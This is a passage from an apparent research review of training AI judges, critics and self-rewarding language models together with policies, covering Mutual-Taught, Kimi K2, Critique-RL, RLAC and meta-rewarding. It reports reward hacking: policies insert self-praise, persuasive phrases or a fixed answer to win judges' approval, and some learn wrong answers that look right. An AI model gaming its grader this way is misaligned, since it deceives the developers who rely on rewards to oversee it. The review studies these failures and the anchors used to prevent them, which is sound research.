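| Test | Scored by | Starting policy | Fixed judge | Mutual-Taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2, adjusted for length | GPT-4 | 23.1 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard (technical problems) | GPT-4 | 20.6 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Answer key | 75.2 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
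| MMLU (general knowledge) | Answer key | 65.7 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Answer key | 78.5 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Answer key | 51.6 | 52.9 | 55.2 |

The large gains all come from tests that GPT-4 scored. On AlpacaEval-2, the same version of GPT-4 also wrote the baseline answers. On the four tests with an answer key, the average hardly moved, from 67.8 to 67.9. Multiple-choice questions measure little of what makes an answer helpful, so the GPT-4 gains still have some value as evidence. But no person compared the answers, so the gains mostly show that GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, not that the policy improved.

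Shi and colleagues also tested the judge itself on RewardBench, a public set of labelled comparisons, where its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two updates. The whole gain came from the reasoning category, which rose by 9.3 points. A loss in ordinary chat cancelled a gain in difficult chat, and safety did not change. Despite the judge's improvement in reasoning, the policy did worse on school mathematics than before training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training prompts, which have little to do with mathematics. The policy trained with a fixed judge declined even more, so retraining the judge did not cause the problem.

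The twice-updated judge was also better than the original for training a model other than the policy it had trained with. Mistral-7B scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval-2 after training against the updated judge and 42.0% after training against the original, with GPT-4 again as the scorer.

### When the update makes the answers worse

Suppose the policy in the toy model moves from a = 0 to a = 1. The true value of its answers rises from 0 to 0.75, so the label "newer is better" is correct. If the policy later moves from a = 2 to a = 3, the value falls from 1 to 0.75, but the method still labels the newer answer as better. The labels therefore become wrong once the policy has gone too far, which is when the judge most needs correcting.

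Both safeguards in Mutual-Taught rely on the old judge's scores. They can catch an update that produces outputs the old judge scores low, such as garbled text. But if the policy got worse by exploiting the old judge, the old judge scores its bad answers highly. Those answers pass both checks, and the new judge then learns to score them higher still.

Shi and colleagues came close to this failure when they divided the policy's training into four smaller updates:

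| Update | Judge's win rate for the new policy (%) | AlpacaEval-2 score from GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

After the fourth update, GPT-4's score fell by 4.6 points, while the judge still preferred the new answers 57.7% of the time. This was below the 60% threshold, so the run stopped and these answers never became training data for the judge. With a 50% threshold, they would have been used. Shi and colleagues chose 60% with the first update's 63.5% in mind, and this run contains only one failure, so the threshold might not work as well elsewhere.

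Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot suggests that it wouldn't, since that version failed despite a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic. Meta then adopted a *maximum* win rate of 65%, which would have ruled out the second and third updates in the table, even though both were improvements. Whether a low or a high win rate is the warning sign seems to depend on how the policy went wrong, and that can't be determined from the old judge's score.

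An earlier method used agreement among the policy's answers instead of progress. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sampled ten answers to each instruction from a 7-billion-parameter policy and grouped them by meaning. If one group was large enough, its highest-scoring answer became the winner and an answer from another group became the loser. They retrained the judge once on these pairs and the original human comparisons, then trained a new policy from the starting model.

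Human raters preferred this policy to a reference model in 57.4% of cases, compared with 55.1% for ordinary RLHF. On 805 instructions, the difference is about 19 answers, which could be chance. The method also can't correct a misconception that the policy repeats in most of its answers, because the misconception wins the vote.

### Kimi K2: from checkable tasks to open-ended writing

An answer key avoids this circularity, but it covers only some of what people ask for. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a model with a trillion parameters, describes an attempt to stretch it further. The model both writes the answers and, as the *critic*, judges them. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it to judge on existing preference data. Two processes then run side by side:

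- **Open-ended prompts.** The model writes several answers, for instance to a request for a story. The critic compares them in pairs using written rubrics, and its ranking provides the reward.
- **Checkable prompts.** The current policy attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming problems, and an answer key or a program marks the results. These marked attempts continually update the critic.

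Moonshot relies on the assumption that a critic that keeps learning to recognise correct solutions will also get better at comparing stories. This training gives the critic an outside signal that a policy grading itself would otherwise lack, but the signal does not directly measure the quality of stories.

The critic's three core rubrics favor clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules, intended to prevent reward hacking, forbid answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh most of the rubrics against its own "internal priors" instead of applying them strictly.

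The appendix acknowledges that this framework may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and the rubric for clarity rewards a single, decisive answer. As a result, the model may overstate its certainty. The same error occurred in the earlier example, where "be helpful" came to mean "sound confident", but here the written instructions cause it.

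Updating the critic on mathematics is unlikely to remove this bias. An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not how much doubt an answer to a medical or political question should express. Such updates could even make the bias worse, because on a problem with one correct answer, the critic should always rank a decisive correct solution above a hedged one.

*Kimi K2* presents the critic's ability to adjust its standards "in lockstep with the policy's evolution" as an advantage. On checkable tasks, these adjustments are corrections because the answer key doesn't change. On open-ended tasks, the critic, which shares the policy's parameters, could equally be drifting with the policy.

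Moonshot's report does not test whether the transfer worked. The finished model writes well by the available measures. An AI judge gave it an 85.0% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. But pre-training, fine-tuning and the rubrics all contributed to those results. To isolate the transfer, Moonshot would have needed to do a second run in which the critic stopped learning from checkable tasks, or to measure how well the critic agreed with people about open-ended answers before and after its updates.

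On RewardBench, Shi and colleagues' judge gained 9.3 points on reasoning but nothing overall on chat and safety. This is a reason for caution because it shows that a judge can improve a great deal in one area without improving elsewhere. It isn't a direct test of Moonshot's method, since the judge's labels came from a different source.

### Self-praise and a rule-based anchor

A program can also check part of the reward directly, without changing the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model trained to predict what a computer will show after an action, such as the text output of a command. An AI judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the rubric score is five times the average rating.

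The policy learned to raise this score without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

The Qwen team responded with three changes. First, for some of the data, a program checks the prediction and awards either 0 or 25 points. The team combines rubric and rule-based rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1 and calls the rule an objective anchor. Second, the judge's instructions now separate predictable content from the rest and require an exact match where the output is fully determined, so self-praise there earns nothing. Third, software passes only the final prediction to the judge, so the judge doesn't see any self-praise in the policy's reasoning.

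The anchor may be weaker than the 9-to-1 ratio suggests. If the ratio is a weighting within each score, an answer that fails the program's check loses 2.5 points. A policy can recover those points by raising its average rating from the judge by about 0.56 on the five-point scale, and a few flattering phrases might be enough to do that. The exact-match requirement probably discourages self-praise more effectively, because it removes the reward for self-praise instead of outweighing it. Moonshot's rule against answers that explain their own merits also targets self-praise, but it depends on the critic detecting violations and enforcing the rule.

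### Feedback that helps without telling right from wrong

Developers can reward a critic when its feedback leads to a better second attempt, instead of grading its verdicts. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what such a critic learns. A policy solves a mathematics problem, the critic declares the solution right or wrong and comments on it, and the policy writes a revised solution. The policy stays frozen while the critic learns, so the experiment tests only half of the joint training loop.

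They began with three rewards that depend only on the policy's solutions:

| Reward for the critic | Wrong, then right | Right, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Emphasis on repair | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When the critic was rewarded for either final correctness or change in correctness, it made fewer correct solutions wrong but did not fix many more incorrect solutions. The two rewards differ only by whether the first solution was right, which the critic can't influence, so it makes sense that they had similar effects.

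The emphasis on repair made the critic aggressive. Under this reward, a critic that spoils four correct solutions and repairs one wrong solution loses 0.8 and gains 1, so its net reward is positive even though the policy now has three fewer correct answers. With each of the three rewards, the critic became better at recognising one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

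On GSM8K, a critic became more helpful while its verdicts got worse. After initial fine-tuning on examples, a 7-billion-parameter critic gave the right verdict on 79.4% of solutions, and 78.8% of the policy's revised solutions were correct. Retroformer, an existing method that rewards the critic through the policy's revisions, raised the accuracy of revised solutions to 80.8% but lowered verdict accuracy to 77.1%. CTRL, which also rewards the critic through the policy's revisions, instead raised verdict accuracy to 83.4%.

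Xi and colleagues train their own critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict matches the answer key. In the second, it earns a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. On the same test, verdict accuracy reached 90.4%, and 87.7% of the revised solutions were correct. Training a critic against an answer key evidently helps on tasks that have one, which supports that part of Moonshot's design.

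### How to score 87% by accepting everything

Verdict accuracy can be a misleading measure and a poor training reward. If a policy answers 87 of 100 problems correctly, a judge that accepts every answer scores 87% without detecting any mistakes.

Another judge might reject 10 of the 13 wrong answers but also 15 of the 87 correct ones. It would be right on only 82 of the 100 answers (72 + 10), but 72 of the 75 answers it accepts, or 96%, would be correct. Training that rewards matching the outcome would still favour the judge that accepts everything, even though that judge gives every answer the same score and so leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

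This is the *base-rate problem*: when one outcome is much more common, a judge can score well by always predicting it. If most answers are wrong, rejecting everything works just as well. The results from Xi and colleagues look different once they are set against the best score a critic could get by giving the same verdict every time:

| Policy and test | Policy's answers correct (%) | Best constant verdict (%) | Retroformer's verdicts (%) | Critique-RL's verdicts (%) |
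|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 36.9 | 63.1 (reject all) | 65.1 | 82.8 |
| 7B, MATH | 45.7 | 54.3 (reject all) | 68.0 | 85.2 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 66.0 | 66.0 (accept all) | 77.6 | 87.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 75.7 (accept all) | 77.1 | 90.4 |

Retroformer's 77.1% on GSM8K is only 1.4 points better than accepting everything. Its 68.0% on MATH, a harder test, is the better result because it is almost 14 points above what always giving the same verdict would score.

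The problem grows as the policy improves. A judge that accepts every answer can gain 24 points of accuracy by learning to find mistakes when 76% of the answers are correct, but only 3 points when 97% are correct, and every false alarm reduces that gain. Xi and colleagues kept the policy frozen, so their critic never encountered this change. In a loop where both models learn, rewarding the judge for raw accuracy would give it less and less incentive to look for errors.

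A simple remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Another is to average the judge's accuracy on the two kinds, which gives 50% to a judge that accepts every answer and about 80% to the judge with 82 correct verdicts.

The judge can also compare two answers, as Moonshot's does, so that it cannot accept both. But a pair is informative only if one answer is right and the other wrong. If the policy is correct half the time, half of random pairs qualify. At 87% correct, 23% do, and at 97%, only 6%. Before reinforcement learning begins, Moonshot selects problems that are moderately difficult for the model. As the policy improves, the judge would learn less from those problems, unless someone adds harder ones.

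### Training the critic alongside the policy

Two recent experiments repeat the training with a frozen critic instead of a learning one, the kind of comparison missing from Meta's reports.

In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the policy carries out tasks in simulated environments and receives a score between 0 and 1 from each environment's own rules. The critic reads the attempt *and the score*, then writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong. The policy tries again once with each diagnosis, and both models learn from the results. The critic's reward is

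ln((1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after))

This formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. Li and colleagues chose it because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to find.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
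| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household chores | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search and question answering | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the learning critic beat the frozen one by 8.3 points on average (the paper reports 9.25, which doesn't match its scores for the individual tasks). On household chores and science experiments, the policy did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic.

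Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen critic became stale as the policy's mistakes changed. They have some independent evidence that the mistakes did change. Another model described the causes of failure early, midway and late in training, and the most common causes shifted. But the critic was frozen from the start, so it also never learned to give useful feedback in these environments. Training a critic with an early policy and then freezing it would separate the effect of staleness from the effect of too little training.

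This critic also avoids the difficulty that Xi and colleagues found, because the environment's fixed rules determine whether an attempt was good and the critic only explains the result. In this report's terms, those rules are the judge and the critic is a retrained adviser. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the rules are biased or incomplete, the critic and the policy will both learn the bias.

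### A critic that must prove its objection

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the critic and the policy compete. The policy writes a short biography, and the critic picks out one claim in it that is probably wrong. An external validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic wins if the claim is wrong, and the policy wins if it is correct. For programming tasks, the critic proposes a test that the code might fail.

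The reasoning is that an answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest check, so a critic that can find it makes the other checks unnecessary. In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter policy, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the method with the critic.

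The base-rate problem doesn't arise in its usual form, because a critic that accepts everything earns no reward. As the policy improves, the critic earns reward less often, but still only by finding real mistakes.

Wu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Set-up | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct (%) |
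|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7 |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Critic learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

With random verdicts, the policy ended slightly worse than it began. Training the two models against each other produced no improvement without the validator.

This table makes a less clear case for updating the critic, since the policy trained with the frozen critic had the higher share of correct facts. Wu and colleagues call that result superficial because the policy achieved it by writing fewer facts. With the learning critic, each biography contained 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more incorrect ones. About 78% of the additional facts were therefore correct, and some readers would not want them at that error rate.

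The critics' success rates are better evidence. By the end of training, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. The policy had learned to avoid the mistakes that the frozen critic looked for. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, while the learning critic stayed above 39%. But the effect on the finished policy was small. Of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the policy solved 150 before training, 153 after training with the learning critic, and 151 after training with the frozen one.

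A critic that keeps learning can adapt as the policy's mistakes change, but it can only flag errors that the validator can check. For example, it would have nothing to flag in a biography that omits its subject's fraud conviction but contains no false statements.

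## Experiments in which the policy grades itself

A self-rewarding model uses the same parameters to write answers and to grade them, then trains on its own grades, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. In the best case, the model becomes a better grader as it becomes better at answering, and its better grades then improve its next answers. But the same loop can also amplify the model's grading errors with each round of training.

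### The first self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the training loop that later work started from. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grades in those examples, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

The loop used no new human data. A separate, fixed model supplied new prompts. The current model wrote four answers to each, graded every answer three times on a five-point scale and averaged the grades. DPO then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and the updated model wrote and graded the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds.

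On AlpacaEval-2, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The average answer also more than doubled in length. The win rates are not adjusted for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of the gain. In a blind comparison, human judges also preferred the later versions, but the judges were the paper's own authors and they looked at only 50 instructions. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

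The judge also seemed to improve. Its ranking of pairs of answers matched people's 78.7% of the time before the loop and 81.7% after it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the test used 541 answers written by people, so it didn't measure how well the judge handled the much longer answers that the policy had begun to write.

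Two details of the set-up make the result harder to interpret as self-correction. First, the grading rubric awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, a clear assistant-like style and expert quality, but has no explicit criterion for correctness. Second, an outside judge limited how far the policy could move in each round. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest answers with the previous ones, and the team used its verdicts to decide when to stop.

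### Grading the grades

In that loop, the model trained on grading only at the start. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added later training on grading by giving the model a third role, the *meta-judge*. The model graded each answer 11 times, then compared the gradings in pairs to decide which followed the rubric better. DPO trained it on the preferred gradings as well as the preferred answers. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four rounds. Only the first two rounds included pairs of gradings, but the last two still changed the judge because it shared parameters with the policy.

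The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point. The last two columns describe the meta-rewarded judge. For the GPT-4 column, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two.

| Round | AlpacaEval-2, self-rewarding (%) | AlpacaEval-2, meta-rewarding (%) | Judge's agreement with people (%) | Judge's agreement with GPT-4 (%) |
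|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 61.7 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 66.6 | 61.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 63.0 | 64.5 |

The four-point final lead that the paper credits to the meta-judge appeared almost entirely in round four, which included no training on gradings. After round three, the lead was only 0.6 points. The two methods also used different length-control settings in round four. Judge training may have had a delayed benefit, but these figures don't show that it did.

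After round two, the judge's agreement with people fell back to where it had started, while its agreement with GPT-4 kept rising. GPT-4 also scored AlpacaEval-2, so a judge moving towards GPT-4 and away from people would produce a rising benchmark score like this one. The evidence for such a shift is weak because the human comparison used human-written answers, the GPT-4 comparison used a model's answers, and changes of two or three points on a few hundred answers could be chance.

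The evidence of growing bias is much clearer. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time in round one and 98% in round two, so almost all of its later choices were predictable from the scores alone. Training on these choices made the judge more generous. Its average score for answers from the original model, which did not change, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Position bias also grew, from 48% to 88% when the two gradings gave the same score.

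Higher scores do no harm if every answer gains equally, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But scores crowded near the maximum leave little room to tell good answers apart. The judge partly got around this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The paper attributes the lack of further progress in judge training in round three to the remaining position bias. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge on pairs whose order follows from how the answers were produced, instead of using the judge's own verdicts as labels.

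### Wrong answers that look right

An answer key lets researchers measure how far a self-grading model's verdicts depart from the truth. A 2026 study of *reference-free* judges, which see a solution but not the correct answer, did this with GSM8K. Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge. It wrote four solutions to each training problem and accepted or rejected each one. DPO then trained the policy to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. The researchers kept the answer key out of training and used it to check 256 other problems.

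The experiment was repeated with five random seeds. For three of them, Qwen3-4B, which was not used in the training, also graded the same answers.

| Seed | Answers Gemma accepted (%) | Answers that were correct (%) | Wrong answers Qwen accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2 → 81.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 34.5 → 61.7 |
| 1 | 65.6 → 86.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 34.5 → 63.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 → 59.8 | 24.2 → 23.0 | 34.5 → 31.0 |
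| 3 | 65.2 → 81.6 | 24.2 → 25.4 | Not tested |
| 4 | 65.2 → 64.1 | 24.2 → 24.2 | Not tested |

In three of the five runs, Gemma accepted far more answers although no more of them were right. The study updates the policy through a small trainable adapter but does not specify whether Gemma also used the adapter when grading, so its grading may have become more lenient. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen, whose weights never changed, accepted the same wrong answers. The policy must have learned to write wrong answers that look right to other models too.

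When Qwen had to solve the problem itself, without seeing Gemma's solution, and accept only a matching answer, its acceptance rate for the wrong answers fell from 62–64% to 0.5–1%, or one or two out of 196. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen solved 93% of the problems, so even if all its mistakes had matched the policy's, it would have accepted only about 7% of wrong answers.

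The order of the judge's steps seems to be what matters. In a related test with a Qwen policy, a judge that read the solution first accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, even though it was told to recompute the answer and reject the solution if unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the solution still in view, it accepted 1.2%. Adding more judges was a poor substitute for this step. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, still passed 55% of wrong answers. When the panel supplied the training reward, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that all three accepted, and the share of wrong answers passed rose from 41% to 73%.

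The comparison favors solving first in some ways. In the Gemma test, the solving judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while Gemma's verdicts during training were limited to 256. The policy also had to answer in a short format with its reasoning mode off, which helps explain why a small judge could solve 93% of problems that the policy mostly got wrong. A model grading itself at the limit of its ability has no such advantage. On programming problems, solving first helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

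Using the solving judge as the training reward prevented the inflation but did not improve the policy's accuracy. Accuracy also did not improve in a control run that used the true answers, so the experiment can't show how much a policy loses by training on self-assigned grades. It is still good evidence that such grades can become meaningless.

### Accuracy collapses while the reward climbs

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows such a loss. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved GSM8K problems. The same model, with its current parameters, then read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". The judge was not trained separately and changed only because it shared the policy's parameters.

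For a while this worked well. Across six runs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a policy rewarded by the answer key. Part of the rise may reflect formatting, because the marking program read only boxed final answers. A frozen copy of the original model did about as well as the changing judge, so the shared updates made little difference in this phase.

When training continued well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", similar to the self-praise in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Averaging the policy's own verdict with those of three frozen models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two of the frozen judges that Rentschler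 and Roberts tested individually. A self-grading loop can therefore fail through ordinary overoptimisation even if the judge does not drift.

Rentschler and Roberts did prevent the collapse by including the correct answer in the judge's input for a small fraction of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

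Rentschler and Roberts suggest that one prompt in a hundred is enough because these examples anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The size of the reward differences may also help explain it. Suppose the policy has become so persuasive that the judge gives "Yes" a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 whatever the answer. The rewards for two solutions then differ by at most ln(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02. On a prompt where the judge can see the true answer, it might give 0.99 to a right solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, a difference of about 4.6, which is more than 200 times as large. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same prompt and doesn't rescale the differences, so a single anchored prompt could outweigh the other 99. If this explanation is right, 1% might not be enough under methods that do rescale, or with a reward that has a fixed minimum.

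### Could a 1% anchor exist without an answer key?

A stored answer to a mathematics problem remains valid however the policy's style changes, so nobody has to check the new solutions. The true answer appears only in the judge's input, so nothing in the policy's input distinguishes anchored prompts from the others. The same empty phrases fail on every anchored problem, so what the policy learns from those problems carries over to the unanchored ones.

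Open-ended tasks could keep the second property, but the other two are harder to reproduce. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 requests for personal advice and people check the answers to 1,000 of them. The cost is modest, but their verdicts apply only to the answers they read, so they have to check again once the policy writes differently. Errors may also vary by subject. If the checked sample is mostly about careers, the policy may learn not to flatter people about their job applications but still flatter them about their marriages.

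Reference answers can make a human contribution last longer. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a self-grading model a good answer to compare with its own attempts, and finds clear gains over grading without one. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained against a strong separate reward model. But this method uses references on far more than 1% of prompts, and a reference written by another model carries over that model's blind spots. A reference also shows only one good way to answer, so a judge may mark down an excellent answer that looks different.

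People can also correct the judge's instructions instead of individual answers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a system for reasoning about driving. When the policy stops improving, an AI agent edits the judge's rubric and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's reasoning score rose from 68 to 83 with the same training budget. This is the most encouraging example of anchoring a judge with sparse human input, because one ruling on a rubric affects every later grade. The method still depends on detecting the disagreements.

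Rentschler and Roberts also tried a less mathematical task, but not with a 1% anchor. They trained a policy to answer questions about a supplied passage, using a reward for matching the known answer and a self-graded reward for staying faithful to the passage. On a separate test with passages that contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4% with the self-graded reward and 61.8% without it. On the kinds of question used in training, average accuracy was lower with it, at 57.0% instead of 62.1%. Every training prompt had a known answer, so this result supports combining the two rewards but doesn't show how few known answers would be enough.

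Known answers can also be an insufficient training signal, and the model's own judgement can add to them. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave policies the correct answer along with each training problem, then gave them random answers at test time. A policy rewarded only for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer it received. A policy rewarded according to its own judgement of whether the reasoning led logically from the question to the answer mostly avoided this, and scored over 80% on the test.

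Purely self-generated rewards have a poorer record. Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a system in which such rewards often failed to produce a reliable internal judge, and conclude that outside human preference data remain necessary.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It proves that a self-rewarding model can become stable over several rounds even after a poor start, and uses this to explain why experiments like the one by Yuan and colleagues succeeded.

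In the theory, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The model doesn't read its answer or apply a rubric, and simply favours whatever it already finds likely. The theory measures the model's starting point by its *condition number*,

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

The condition number κ is 2 if the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, and 100 if that probability is 0.01. When κ is high, the model spreads its probability over many answers and rarely samples its top answer, so it has little data from which to learn to raise that answer's probability.

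The first theorem concerns a single round. It counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. For some hard problem, any self-rewarding method that uses n samples must have a failure rate of at least roughly

√(κ₀ × ln M / n)

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and M is the number of models the method can choose between. Four times as many samples would halve this bound, but a starting model with κ₀ in the thousands would need a very large number of them.

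The second theorem covers T rounds with n samples in each. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between a top answer and the next most likely one. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that repeated rounds let a model recover from a bad start when a single round would fail.

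The formula gives much less support to this conclusion than it appears to. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the term that shrinks is no larger than the term that stays, even after one round. With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the expression in square brackets is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and never falls below 10. Further rounds can at most halve the bound, and the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors that could be larger than two. Leaving the starting model out of c would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then have to assume that the model was already reasonably confident after the first round.

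### Confident is not the same as correct

Even a much stronger version of the theorem would not guarantee good answers, because "success" here means that the model is confident in its own top answer. That confidence is useful only if the top answer was already right. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external true preference.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. The starting model assigns probabilities of 40% to 12, 35% to 15 and 25% to 18. With log-probability as the score and a KL penalty of β = 1, an ideal update squares each probability and rescales the results.

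| Round | Probability of 12 (wrong) | Probability of 15 (right) | Probability of 18 (wrong) | 1 / top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.0 |

By the theorem's standard, this is a complete success. If the starting probabilities of 12 and 15 had been swapped, the same updates would have made the model almost certain of the correct answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds the same mechanism in a range of methods whose rewards come from the model itself. These methods sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its confidence matches correctness and reinforces its errors when it doesn't.

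So the theorem is consistent with the collapses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves almost the same convergence for policies rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, and calls it model collapse. The probability of the most likely answer goes to one even if that answer is wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that such training will remain useful as long as the majority vote is more reliable than the model's individual answers. That condition can hold early in training and fail later, because once all the answers agree, the vote is no more reliable than any one of them.

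The theorem also doesn't cover how Rentschler and Roberts' policy failed. Their reward was a verdict on the solution, so the policy could raise it by adding persuasive text. The theory's reward is the probability of the answer, which leaves no separate verdict to influence. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also don't clearly show the pattern that the theory predicts. Their AlpacaEval-2 win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first self-rewarding round and 5.1 in the second, although *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites them as an example of large early gains followed by a plateau.

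Real training can also go wrong in ways that sharpening doesn't explain. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. In two published examples from late in training, the model reached the right result in its reasoning, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. 0 is very unlikely to have been its most common answer to both questions at the start. The model had found an answer it could give on every attempt, and it received full reward both times. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

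## Whether the reading of written principles shifts between rounds

Training the policy and the judge leaves the written principles unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee a stable standard, because the policy learns from the judge's verdicts rather than from the document. If the judge finds fewer violations in each round, developers may have edited the text, the judge may be applying the same text differently, or the policy may have moved to answers that the text doesn't clearly cover.

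Take a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave: provide information without giving regulated advice. A parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old. In round one, the policy replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, and the judge finds a violation. The next two rounds could go in any of these invented ways:

| What changes | Round 2 | Round 3 |
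|---|---|---|
| The text | Developers exempt products sold without a prescription. The judge accepts the answer. | Developers also exempt replies to people who ask for a direct answer. The judge accepts more answers. |
| The reading | The rule and the answer stay the same, but the judge is now unsure. | The judge treats "try it for a few weeks" as a personal opinion and accepts it. |
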